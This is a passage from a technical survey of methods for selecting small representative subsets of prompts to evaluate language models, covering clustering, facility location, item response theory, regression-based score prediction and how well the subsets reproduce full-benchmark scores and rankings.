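the total distance from each prompt in the pool to its nearest medoid. The best-known algorithm is Partitioning Around Medoids, which Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. It builds a starting set, then swaps a medoid for another prompt whenever this lowers the total. As *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering* (2020) explains, the distance can be any measure of dissimilarity, so k-medoids works even when there are no embeddings to average.

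### A hundred prompts and two places

Suppose a tester has a pool of 100 prompts for an assistant for job seekers but can use only two. An embedding places the prompts along a line. Fifty are requests for a cover letter, at position 0, and 49 are requests for help with a résumé, at position 4. One, at position 30, is from a user with chest pain.

K-center, which minimizes the largest distance from any prompt to the suite, picks the chest-pain prompt and one prompt from a large group. Every other prompt is then within 4 of the suite. K-medoids, which minimizes the total distance, picks a cover letter and a résumé. The total is 26, all of it from the chest-pain prompt. Replacing the résumé with the chest-pain prompt would raise the total to 49 × 4 = 196.

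The table shows how each suite affects the score if the model treats all prompts of one kind alike and k-center chose a cover letter from the large groups. The weighted columns multiply each prompt's result by the share of the pool for which that prompt is the nearest in the suite.

| Model fails on | True failure rate | K-center, plain | K-center, weighted | K-medoids, plain | K-medoids, weighted |
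|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 50% | 50% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Résumés | 49% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Chest pain | 1% | 50% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

K-medoids' score is never off by more than one percentage point, but the method can't detect the failure on chest pain, which could kill someone. K-center detects that failure but selects no résumés. Weighting corrects k-center's score in the last row but makes it much worse in the first, because the cover letter now also stands for 49 résumés that it doesn't resemble in the way that matters. The weights don't change k-medoids' score here because the chest-pain prompt joins the résumé cluster, so both clusters have 50 members.

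In this pool, k-means would make the same choice as k-center and give the chest-pain prompt its own cluster, because k-means squares distances. *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids* (2023) cites this squaring to explain why an average is more sensitive to outliers than a medoid. Isolating the chest-pain prompt leaves a squared error of 396, compared with 662 for separating the two large groups. The two large groups then form one cluster centered at 1.98, and the prompt nearest that center is a cover letter.

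The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. With squared distances, k-medoids would still prefer the two large groups, but only narrowly (676 to 784), and an outlier beyond position 32 would displace one of them. For text embeddings of length 1, cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) is exactly half the squared distance, so a tester who runs k-medoids on cosine distances is using squared distances, perhaps without realizing it.

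### Facility location

Facility location works with similarities instead of distances. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. If $w_{ij}\ge 0$ is the similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$, the value of a suite $A$ is

$$f(A)=\sum_{i\in V}\max_{j\in A} w_{ij},$$

where $V$ is the whole pool. Each prompt in the pool counts only its similarity to the nearest prompt in the suite, and the tester looks for the $k$ prompts that make the sum as large as possible. Lindgren, Wu and Dimakis (2017), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization*, describe this as the maximization version of the k-medians problem. If distance is one minus similarity, the k-medoids total is simply the number of prompts minus $f(A)$, so both methods have the same best suite.

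Finding that suite is NP-hard too, so the program usually builds one greedily again, adding whichever prompt raises $f$ the most. In the earlier pool of two router questions (similarity 0.9) and one about medicines (similarity 0.1 to each), either router question would score 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.0 as the first choice and the medical question would score 1.2, so the program picks a router question. The other router question would then add only 0.1 and the medical question 0.9, so the program picks the medical question next. Unlike greedy search with determinants, greedy search with facility location has a clear first choice, the most typical prompt.

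The greedy method works well because $f$ has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding a prompt to a larger suite never helps more than adding it to a smaller one inside it. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the value of the best suite of $k$ prompts. If the program added all $k$ of those prompts to its current suite $A$, the value would reach at least $\mathrm{OPT}$. With diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least $\mathrm{OPT}-f(A)$, so one of them closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps,

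$$\mathrm{OPT}-f(A)\le\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^k\mathrm{OPT}\le\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{e},$$

which means that the greedy suite has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Lindgren and colleagues note that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard.

This guarantee is weaker when expressed in terms of distance. Suppose the best suite for a pool of 100 prompts has a value of 95, so the total distance is 5. The guarantee allows a greedy suite with a value of 60 and a total distance of 40, eight times as much. It also applies only to similarity and does not limit the error in a model's score.

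Yao and colleagues also used facility location to rank their 35 benchmarks, based only on the text of the prompts. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, came first. MMLU-Pro, the second-largest benchmark in the pool, came 25th because MMLU already covered its subjects, and the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics competition came 34th, long after the 2025 edition. This order makes sense for removing repetition, but MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, so a tester comparing strong models might well prefer it.

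### Why the similarity table is sparse

Greedy facility location requires a table of the similarities between every pair of prompts. For a pool of 61,498 prompts, the table has about 3.8 billion entries, so researchers often keep only the largest similarities in each row and set the rest to zero.

Dropping small similarities saves memory and can also keep later choices useful. Yao and colleagues found that with the full table, one well-placed prompt is at least slightly similar to most of the pool, so the first few choices capture nearly all the attainable value and the gains from later ones shrink by several orders of magnitude. They therefore keep only the $t=\lceil \alpha n/k\rceil$ largest entries in each row, where $n$ is the size of the pool and $k$ is the number of prompts to select. To select 200 prompts with $\alpha=1$, they keep 308 similarities per row, or half a percent of the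 table. If $\alpha$ is too small, each candidate covers only a handful of prompts, all the gains are nearly equal, and the order of selection becomes largely arbitrary. If it is too large, the first few choices again capture nearly all the value.

Lindgren and colleagues prove that deleting small similarities reduces a suite's value only slightly under a condition the tester can check. Suppose the tester wants $k$ prompts, and some other set of $\beta k$ prompts includes at least one of the $t$ nearest neighbors of every prompt in the pool. Then the best suite for the sparse table has at least $1/(1+\beta)$ of the best value possible with the full table. In their collections of about 7,000 items, ten items met this condition when $t$ was 150. For a selection of 40, $\beta$ is therefore 0.25, and the loss is at most 20 percent.

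Yao and colleagues also set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so a prompt can stand only for others in its own benchmark. This works like stratification, with the benchmarks as strata. Even without this restriction, facility location did better than random selection.

### Equal votes or cluster weights

Clustering can produce either a varied suite or a miniature of the pool, depending on how the tester counts the results. If the job-seeker suite has three places, k-center, k-means and k-medoids can all cover the pool perfectly with a cover letter, a résumé and the chest-pain prompt. A plain average gives each kind of request a third of the score. Weighting by cluster size gives them 50, 49 and 1 percent:

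$$\hat\mu_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{N_c}{N}\,y_c,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of prompts in cluster $c$ and $y_c$ is the result on its representative. If the model fails only on chest pain, the plain failure rate is 33 percent and the weighted rate is 1 percent. Both come from the same three answers.

Ailem and colleagues tried several intermediate versions. In one, they scored models on the medoids alone. In two others, they used all the prompts but gave more weight either to those far from their medoid, to emphasize variety, or to those close to it. Both kept each cluster's total weight proportional to its size. Scores shifted by as much as 10 percent across the alternative weightings.

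*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tested software that detects machine-written text on a subset of a benchmark. It grouped the texts into 12 clusters and took the 174 closest to each cluster's center. The detectors' accuracies followed a similar pattern to those on the full benchmark, but several were higher. Taking the same number from every cluster may have overrepresented small, easy clusters. Texts near a center may also be easier than unusual ones in the same cluster. If so, weighting the clusters would not remove the error.

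A tester can avoid the second problem by treating the clusters as strata and drawing prompts from each at random. As in any stratified sample, the weighted score is then right on average, and drawing two or more prompts per cluster lets the tester estimate the standard error. A random member may be less typical of its cluster than the medoid, but that seems an acceptable drawback for a published score.

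### When the pool is skewed

Weighting by cluster size makes a suite match its pool, including any imbalance in the pool. MMLU-Pro supplies 12,032 of the pool's 61,498 prompts, or about 20 percent, and MMLU supplies even more. A score weighted this way would depend heavily on multiple-choice academic questions simply because those benchmarks are large. Yao and colleagues avoided this by averaging within each benchmark and then weighting the benchmarks equally, so a competition with a few dozen problems counts as much as MMLU-Pro. Neither weighting reflects how often users make each kind of request.

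A tester with access to usage records can replace the pool shares with usage shares. The tester draws a random sample of logged requests, embeds them with the model used for the prompts, and assigns each to the nearest prompt in the suite. If a share $u_c$ of the requests goes to representative $c$, the new estimate is $\sum_c u_c\,y_c$. Suppose the job-seeker assistant moves to a general help page and its traffic becomes 20 percent cover letters, 70 percent résumés and 10 percent medical questions. The estimated failure rate of a model that fails only on the chest-pain prompt then rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

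This corrects the mix of topics, but one prompt now stands for a tenth of all traffic, and a model's performance on a question about chest pain may poorly predict its performance on questions about sleep. The tester should add prompts wherever $u_c$ is large. Some requests will also be far from every prompt in the suite, and assigning them to the nearest one is little better than guessing. Setting a maximum distance and reporting the share of traffic beyond it would be more honest.

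### Using earlier models' answers

Choosing representative prompts depends on how closeness between prompts is defined. Models often give different results on prompts with similar text embeddings, so some researchers instead represent each prompt by how earlier models answered it.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) records how confident a set of earlier models were in the correct answer to each question. Two questions are close if these confidences rise and fall together from model to model. K-medoids then groups close questions into clusters and selects one question, called an anchor point, to represent each cluster. The score weights each anchor point by the size of its cluster. In a sample of six MMLU subjects, high school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair, yet their questions were often not nearest neighbors in the models' results.

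Correlated questions can differ in difficulty. If three models have confidences of 90, 80 and 70 percent on one question and 50, 40 and 30 percent on another, the two questions are almost perfectly correlated, but substituting one for the other would distort an average. Vivek and colleagues therefore intend the weighted score only for ranking models. To predict performance, they fit a line for each question in a cluster that estimates a model's confidence on it from the model's confidence on the cluster's anchor point.

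Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used k-means on a simpler record, a list showing which earlier models got each question right. They also tried item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Their version gives the probability that model $l$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$p_{il}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^\top\theta_l+\beta_i)}.$$

Here $\theta_l$ lists the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ measures how much the question depends on each ability, and a higher $\beta_i$ means a harder question. With a single ability, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, models with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 have 12, 50 and 88 percent chances of success. A program estimates these numbers from past results, then clusters the questions by $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. This reduces hundreds of past results per question to at most 16 numbers. Clustering this way also worked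 better for 40 models specialized in areas such as biology and finance, whose patterns of success differed from those of the earlier models.

| | Text embeddings | Anchor points | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | The prompts, and an embedding model | At least ten earlier models' results on the whole pool | Results from many earlier models (about 300 for MMLU in *tinyBenchmarks*) |
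| Close prompts have | Similar meaning | Results that rise and fall together | Similar difficulty and required abilities |
| To place a new request | Embed it | Run and grade the earlier models on it | Run and grade the earlier models on it |

The last row makes usage weights much harder to apply to clusters based on answers. Logged requests rarely come with a correct answer, so someone would have to grade every earlier model's reply to a request before assigning that request to a cluster.

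The representation is also unstable when there are too few earlier models. Yao and colleagues had 18. They used item response theory to estimate how similar the prompts were to each other, and compared the estimates from different subsets of those models. The correlation ranged from 0.92 on one benchmark to 0.30 on another. Text embeddings don't have this problem, although Yao and colleagues did use some models' scores to choose $\alpha$ for their sparse table. For tests given to people, *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) found that embeddings of new questions could replace most of the information that normally comes from trial respondents. This finding may not carry over to prompts for language models, because the wording of test questions for people often reveals which trait they measure.

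Researchers disagree about whether representing questions by their text or by past answers gives more accurate scores. Yao and colleagues did better with text, but Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, report that methods without past answers generally have much larger errors. In their main comparison, Anchor Points did worse than random selection, but it had only five earlier models, half its usual minimum. Past answers are most useful when there is a long record of similar systems. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies one such case, in which developers use past results from an agent already in use to choose a fixed set of questions for later runs. Past answers become less useful as new models differ more from earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found this for models stronger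 than those in the record.

For safety suites, past answers have a more serious weakness. Any two prompts that every earlier model passed have identical records, even if one is about a recipe and the other about an overdose, so clustering by those records can leave a single prompt to represent all of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discards prompts on which earlier models' results hardly varied, since these can't help to distinguish those models. But a new model may be the first to fail on one of the discarded prompts. Testers who use past answers to shorten a safety suite should sample separately from the prompts that every model passed, choosing by text or at random.

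## How well small subsets reproduce full scores and rankings

Testers who shorten a benchmark to save money hope that the smaller subset will give the same scores or rankings as the full pool. How closely the two match is called subset fidelity. Researchers measure it by taking models that have already answered every prompt, hiding most of the results, and checking how well the remaining results reproduce the full scores or rankings.

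Three large comparisons disagree less than they seem to about whether careful selection is worth the effort, because the three groups were trying to reproduce different things. Yao and colleagues report that 80 prompts chosen by facility location reproduce scores much better than 80 random ones. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* reports that random subsets do slightly better than carefully spaced ones of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompts matters little compared with what the tester does with the results.

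### Eighty prompts for 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues tested 18 models on all 61,498 prompts in their pool. Each model's score is its average across the 35 benchmarks, which all count equally. Let $s_m$ be the score of model $m$ on the full pool and $\hat s_m$ its score on the subset. With $M$ models, the overall relative error is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|\hat s_m-s_m|}{s_m}.$$

They also calculated this error separately for tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics, and averaged the five results. This is a harder test, because errors in different categories can't cancel out. If a model scores 50 percent in both coding and mathematics on the full suite, but 60 and 40 percent on the subset, the error is zero overall and 20 percent by category.

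The table shows some of their results as percentages. All the methods except the last choose prompts without using any model's answers, though some tuning for facility location did use them.

| Method | Overall, 80 prompts | By category, 80 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts | By category, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 17.4 |
| Facility location | 5.0 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
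| K-means | 8.0 | 25.4 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| K-center | 13.9 | 29.0 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| DPP, centered embeddings | 7.7 | 26.6 | 7.5 | 15.9 |
| DPP, cosines | 12.9 | 40.5 | 11.8 | 39.5 |
| DPP, dot products | 23.8 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 22.7 |
| DPP, dot products, shared information | 6.0 | 24.4 | 4.8 | 20.2 |
| Hardest prompts | 69.3 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 |

Facility location did best in three of the four columns and stayed ahead at almost every size from 70 to 200 prompts. The agreement across sizes is limited evidence, since every size used the same 18 models and the same pool. At 80 prompts, its lead over random choice is a little over two standard errors, which were estimated from only three groups of six models.

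The results for determinantal point processes depend heavily on the kernel. With dot-product similarity, the overall error at 80 prompts was 23.8 percent when the program maximized the determinant and 6.0 percent when it maximized the information shared with the prompts left out. With cosine similarity, maximizing the determinant gave the lower error (12.9 against 20.2 percent). A tester with a new pool and no full results to check against could not tell which version to trust.

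Even the best method is weak on individual categories. With an error of 14.1 percent, a true coding score of 50 percent is estimated about 7 points too high or too low. That may be accurate enough for tracking a model's overall progress during training, but it's a poor basis for choosing a coding assistant.

### Four benchmarks, one at a time

The proximity-graph paper covers more models but much smaller pools. It uses existing results from 66 models on four benchmarks: GPQA (446 science questions), IFEval (541 tests of following instructions), and 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems. It shortens each benchmark separately and compares the resulting model rankings with the full-benchmark rankings across 2,558 combinations of benchmark, embedding, distance, threshold and algorithm.

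A higher threshold leaves a smaller suite. The table gives average rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$) for the independent sets and for random samples of about the same size.

| Threshold (percentile) | Prompts kept, on average | Independent set | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 231 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 20th | 154 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50th | 68 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 80th | 28 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 90th | 17 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
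| 95th | 11 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The first two rows correspond to removing 64 to 82 percent of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, so a tester can discard most of a benchmark and keep nearly the same ranking. Random deletion preserves the ranking just as well, and clearly better once the suite is small.

The researchers then made a stricter comparison, testing the independent set from each configuration against 1,000 random subsets of exactly the same size. The median independent set beat only about 16 percent of its random subsets. Very bad outcomes were rare, though, since 93 percent of the independent sets beat the worst of their 1,000 random subsets. For the version the paper recommends, at the 20th percentile, the correlation was within 0.007 of the median random subset's on all four benchmarks. That comparison slightly favors the independent set, because the researchers chose the recommended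 version partly for its results on these same benchmarks.

Other selectors gave similar results. At the same sizes, average correlations were 0.987 for k-medoids, 0.986 for random sampling, 0.984 for k-means, 0.983 for independent sets and 0.982 for k-center. These differences are too small to matter in practice. Anchor points, which need the results of earlier models, reached 0.971 on models held out from the selection, compared with 0.983 for random sampling. They beat random sampling only at the smallest sizes, mostly because of GPQA.

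The independent sets did stand out for category balance. Although they were chosen without any labels, they spread prompts over the categories more evenly than 92 percent of random subsets on MMLU-Pro, 96 percent on GPQA and over 99 percent on Omni-MATH. Rerunning the randomized algorithms also produced very similar rankings, with an average concordance of 0.95, where 1 means identical. This repeatability is useful to anyone who wants to regenerate a suite, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

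#### What a correlation of 0.975 leaves out

With 66 models, a rank correlation ($\rho$) of 0.975 still allows a typical displacement of about four places. The recommended subset of GPQA had that correlation but shared only three of its top five models with the full benchmark. A random subset of the same size would have shared about four on average. Rank correlations are high partly because the models differ so much in performance, with GPQA scores from 17 to 80 percent.

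The number of prompts needed also depends on the benchmark. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents, each with two sets of supporting software, on a large collection of benchmarks. Across the 52 benchmarks with at least ten tasks, ranking the 16 systems on three representative tasks per benchmark gave an average correlation of 0.923 with the full ranking. The correlation was 0.99 on WideSearch, whose tasks test similar abilities, but 0.75 on CyberGym, whose tasks are more varied. Part of the ranking was easy to recover because the systems included models as far apart in ability as GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.6.

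### Why random sampling wins in one study and loses in the other

The most likely explanation is that the larger pool mixes benchmarks of very different sizes. MMLU and MMLU-Pro supply 42 percent of its prompts, while three mathematics competitions supply 30 prompts each, yet all five count equally in the score. If the random baseline was a simple draw from the pool, a sample of 80 would contain about 34 prompts from the two big benchmarks and cover only about 18 of the 35 benchmarks. Yao and colleagues leave benchmarks with no selected prompts out of the average, so a random sample would often estimate the average of an easier or harder set of benchmarks than the full 35.

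Suppose a model scores 90 percent on 9,900 prompts from a large benchmark and 30 percent on 100 prompts from a small one. A tester can use 20 prompts from the combined pool.

| Score to reproduce | True value | 20 random prompts | 10 prompts from each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt counts equally | 89.4% | Right on average, with a standard error of 7 points | A plain average gives 60%, about 29 points too low |
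| Each benchmark counts equally | 60% | 82% chance of missing the small benchmark, which gives about 90% | Right on average, with a standard error of about 9 points |

Random sampling works well for the first target and poorly for the second. The four benchmarks in the proximity-graph study had the first kind of target, since every prompt in a benchmark counted equally. The 35-benchmark study had the second kind.

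Stratification could account for much of facility location's success. Yao and colleagues allowed each prompt to represent only others from its own benchmark, but none of their baselines is a random sample stratified by benchmark. For a rough estimate of how such a sample would have performed, suppose a typical model scores 60 percent overall and its grades have a variance of 0.2 within each benchmark. Eighty prompts spread evenly over the benchmarks would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2/80}$, or 5 points. The average error would be about 4 points, which is 6.7 percent of the score and halfway between random choice (8.4 percent) and facility location (5.0 percent). The assumptions are plausible guesses, so this doesn't show that half the advantage comes from stratifying, but it does show that a stratified random sample would have been a strong baseline.

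Without the restriction, facility location also beat random selection. This result is inconclusive, because a method that selects prompts to represent the whole pool will tend to cover more benchmarks than a random draw, even without benchmark labels.

Different error measures can't explain the conflict. The larger study reports errors in scores and the proximity-graph study concentrates on rankings, but random sampling did better than independent sets on both. At the two mildest thresholds, its estimates of a model's accuracy were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 3.5 for independent sets. With 64 prompts from Omni-MATH, both random sampling and the recommended independent set had a rank correlation of 0.98, but scores were off by 3.9 points with random sampling and 13.2 with the independent set. Spacing the prompts out changed the mix of difficulty, which moved all the models'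 scores in a similar way and left their order almost intact. Anyone who plans to publish the scores should therefore check their error even when the rank correlation is high.

The two studies do agree about k-center, which did no better than random sampling in the smaller pools and clearly worse in the large one at 80 prompts. In both studies, methods that select typical prompts did better than those that select distant ones. *Data Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) had already found that no selection method was best on every measure across six language benchmarks, and the later results give little reason to expect such a method.

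### Near neighbors are not interchangeable

Removing a prompt because a similar one remains makes sense only if models do about equally well on both. On GPQA, models were hardly more likely to have the same outcome on a discarded prompt and its nearest kept neighbor than on control pairs matched on category and difficulty. The same was true of two more benchmarks in the proximity-graph study.

| Benchmark | Same outcome on neighbors | Same outcome on control pairs |
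|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Among prompts of the same category and difficulty, closeness in the embedding is almost no help in predicting whether a model will pass. Neighboring prompts are only slightly more alike in difficulty than random pairs. The correlation between neighbors in the share of models that solved them was between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with zero for random pairs. On MMLU-Pro it was 0.10, barely above the 0.09 for random pairs from the same category, so a category label would have been about as informative as the embedding.

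These weak correlations help explain why a random sample is so hard to beat. Stratifying a sample reduces the squared error by about the share of the variance that lies between strata. If prompts in the same neighborhood have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, stratifying by neighborhood would reduce the squared error by at most 10 to 20 percent, and the typical error by 5 to 11 percent. A selector that also distorts the mix of difficulty can easily add more error than stratifying removes.

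"Neighbor" is a loose term here, because the threshold linked the closest fifth of all pairs. Two copies of a question that differ only in the names may well be interchangeable, but these benchmarks probably contain too few such copies for a tester to discard three quarters of the prompts without losing anything.

### Predicting the score instead of averaging

A tester who has earlier models' results on the full benchmark can combine them with a new model's grades on a subset to estimate its full score. Zhang and colleagues compared eleven ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They treated three quarters of the models as already known and used only 50 prompts for each of the rest.

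Their simplest method picks the 50 prompts at random and fits a ridge regression. If $y_i(f)$ is the grade of model $f$ on prompt $i$ and $C$ is the set of chosen prompts, the predicted score is

$$\hat s(f)=w_0+\sum_{i\in C}w_i\,y_i(f).$$

The program chooses the weights $w_i$ that come closest to the known models' full scores, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w_0,w}\ \sum_{f}\big(s(f)-\hat s(f)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i\in C}w_i^2.$$

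Without the penalty, 50 adjustable weights could fit chance patterns in the scores of about 60 models almost perfectly, then predict the next model's score poorly. A question gets a large weight if success on it has correlated with a high overall score, whether or not that kind of prompt is common.

Predicting scores by regression from a random sample reduced the error by 37 percent on average across the benchmarks, compared with taking the sample's plain average. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the one that predicted best in cross-validation increased the reduction only to 42 percent, so most of the gain came from the regression and very little from choosing the prompts. The previous best method, which combines clusters with item response theory, reduced the error by 30 percent.

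The paper's average errors don't quite support its further claim that a plain average over twice as many prompts beats every other method. One hundred random prompts gave an error of 3.3 points, while regression on 50 gave 2.9. In theory, doubling a random sample cuts its error by about 29 percent, less than the 37 percent reduction from regression. Still, the difference is small, and running 50 more prompts may be easier than assembling complete results for dozens of earlier models.

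Careful selection may matter more when the subset is very small. Yao and colleagues predicted a model's scores on all 57 MMLU subjects from its scores on a few, using the results of thousands of other models. One subject chosen by facility location explained 86 percent of the variation in the remaining scores, compared with 77 percent for a random subject. With five subjects, the figures were 92 and 89 percent.

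### Models stronger than any seen before

People usually run benchmarks on new models because they expect these models to be better than the old ones. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues fitted their methods to the weakest half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 50 prompts.

| Method | Models similar to earlier ones | Stronger models |
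|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample, ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted by cluster | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Clusters combined with item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst because it pulls predictions toward the earlier models' average, which is also what had made it accurate. Suppose the earlier models' scores are spread evenly between 30 and 50 percent. A sample of 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of those scores, so an unusual result is more likely to be luck than ability. The best straight-line prediction is then roughly 24 plus 0.4 times the sample score. A model with a true score of 44 that gets a lucky 52 on the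 sample receives a prediction of 45, which is close to its true score. But a new model that truly scores 80, and gets 80 on the sample, receives a prediction of 56.

Running more prompts barely reduces ridge regression's error on stronger models, because the error comes from bias rather than random sampling error. With 200 prompts, it was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0.

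#### A correction that fails safely

Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, is a method from the statistics of missing data that Zhang and colleagues adapted to this problem. It uses predictions too, but only to correct the sample average. For each new model, a regression learns from the 50 graded prompts how earlier models' results on a prompt relate to the new model's result. It then predicts a grade $\hat y_i$ for every prompt in the benchmark. With a simple random sample, their formula reduces to

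$$\hat\mu_{\text{AIPW}}=\bar y_C+\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\hat y_i\right),$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample and $N$ that of the benchmark. This is the correction from the section on automatic scores with $b_h=1$ and a single stratum, and with earlier models in place of the judge. If the predictions average 70 percent on the sample but 64 percent on the whole benchmark, the sample was probably too easy, so the method subtracts 6 points.

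If the new model is much stronger than the old ones, the predictions may be 20 points too low for every prompt. Both terms in the brackets are then 20 points too low, and the error cancels. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is roughly the plain average. Good predictions reduce the variance by up to a fraction $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between predicted and actual grades. At a correlation of 0.5, they reduce the variance by at most a quarter, which lowers the typical error by at most about 13 percent.

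In the experiment with stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, with an average reduction of 12.6 percent. The gain is modest for the effort, and it shrank to 2.3 percent with 200 prompts. It also depends on how much the new model resembles the earlier ones. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 examples was more accurate on average than a plain average of 100, but it was less accurate for the models least like the earlier ones. For a new frontier model, a larger random sample with a plain average is probably safer if the budget allows.

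### Choosing questions that help a regression

If the tester will use a regression to predict the full score, the questions should be chosen to help it predict. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats each question as a possible input to the regression and selects inputs with a standard method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR).

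The method relies on mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X_i$ be the earlier models' results on question $i$ and $Y$ their scores on the full benchmark. The program starts with the question that has the most information about $Y$. At each later step, it adds the question with the highest value of

$$\frac{I(X_i,Y)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}I(X_i,X_j)},$$

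where $C$ is the set chosen so far. A question scores well if it goes along with overall performance and differs from the questions already in the set. This is a kind of diversity sampling, but it looks for variety in models' results instead of in the text.

For the prediction, Bowyer and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which can take account of pairs of questions. Passing two particular questions may say more about a model than the two passes do separately. The program compares models $a$ and $b$ through

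$$\kappa(a,b)=(\text{number of chosen questions that both passed}+1)^2$$

and predicts a new model's score from a weighted sum of its similarities to the earlier models. The square is what brings in the pairs.

They tested this on 13 benchmarks with pass-or-fail grades, keeping 5, 10 or 15 percent of the questions. With results from 30 or 50 earlier models, the combination had smaller errors and higher rank correlations than all the alternatives, including the random samples with ridge regression that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. It was also more likely to choose the same questions when they repeated the process with different earlier models. So selecting questions can improve on regression with random samples, at least when the selection uses past results and the new models are like the old ones.

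Estimates of mutual information become unreliable with very few earlier models, and in that case clustering with item response theory had smaller errors. On benchmarks that grade summaries on a continuous scale, mRMR did not consistently beat a search through 10,000 random sets. On programming benchmarks, the researchers chose questions using success on one attempt, then predicted success on at least one of several. With 5 percent of the questions, anchor points and mRMR both did much better than the other methods, but with 10 or 15 percent, anchor points combined with regression clearly did best. One reason may be that mRMR tends to select questions of medium difficulty, and difficulty depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a programming problem one time in ten will usually fail it on a single attempt but almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 attempts.

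The earlier models covered the whole range of scores, so most of the new ones fell inside it, which favored regression. Even so, the predictions tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. When Bowyer and colleagues trained only on weaker models and tested on stronger ones, an AIPW-type correction did best, as it had in the earlier study. Holding out whole model families narrowed the differences between methods, but mRMR with kernel regression generally still performed best.

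The method is therefore well suited to testing successive versions of one model during training. Like other methods based on past answers, it is less suitable for safety testing, because its selection criteria don't favor questions that every earlier model passed.

### A faithful copy of the wrong mixture

All of these studies treat the full benchmark as the truth. None compares a subset's score with a model's behavior in use. If $\hat R$ is the score from the subset, $R_{\text{bench}}$ the score on the full benchmark and $R_{\text{use}}$ the score on real requests, then

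$$|\hat R-R_{\text{use}}|\le|\hat R-R_{\text{bench}}|+|R_{\text{bench}}-R_{\text{use}}|.$$

Subset fidelity concerns only the first term on the right. Better selection can reduce that term to zero, but the tester learns nothing about the other term from it.

The example with four kinds of request shows how misleading a faithful subset can be. In a suite with 100 prompts of each kind, model A failed 12.75 percent of the time and model B 4.75 percent, although A failed less often in actual traffic. A subset that reproduced the suite perfectly would rank the models wrongly for that traffic. Now suppose a tester keeps 100 everyday questions, 50 coding questions, 16 about health or law, and no disclosures of self-harm. The expected failure rates are about 2.9 percent for A and 4.4 percent for B, almost exactly the rates in use. By the standards of this literature, that subset would be a failure,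 since it reverses the ranking of the full suite. (It would also hide A's dangerous responses to people who disclose self-harm, which neither measure of agreement would reveal.)

When a subset ranks models differently from the full benchmark, the proximity-graph paper describes how the mix of categories has changed, without treating either ranking as more correct. Deciding between the two would take evidence from outside the benchmark, such as a random sample of real requests to the same models.

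## Finding rare safety-relevant failures

A small subset can reproduce a benchmark's scores almost exactly and still leave out every prompt on which the model is dangerous, because rare failures hardly affect an average. To find a rare failure, a tester needs at least one prompt that triggers it. If a kind of case makes up a share $p$ of the pool, the chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one is

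$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

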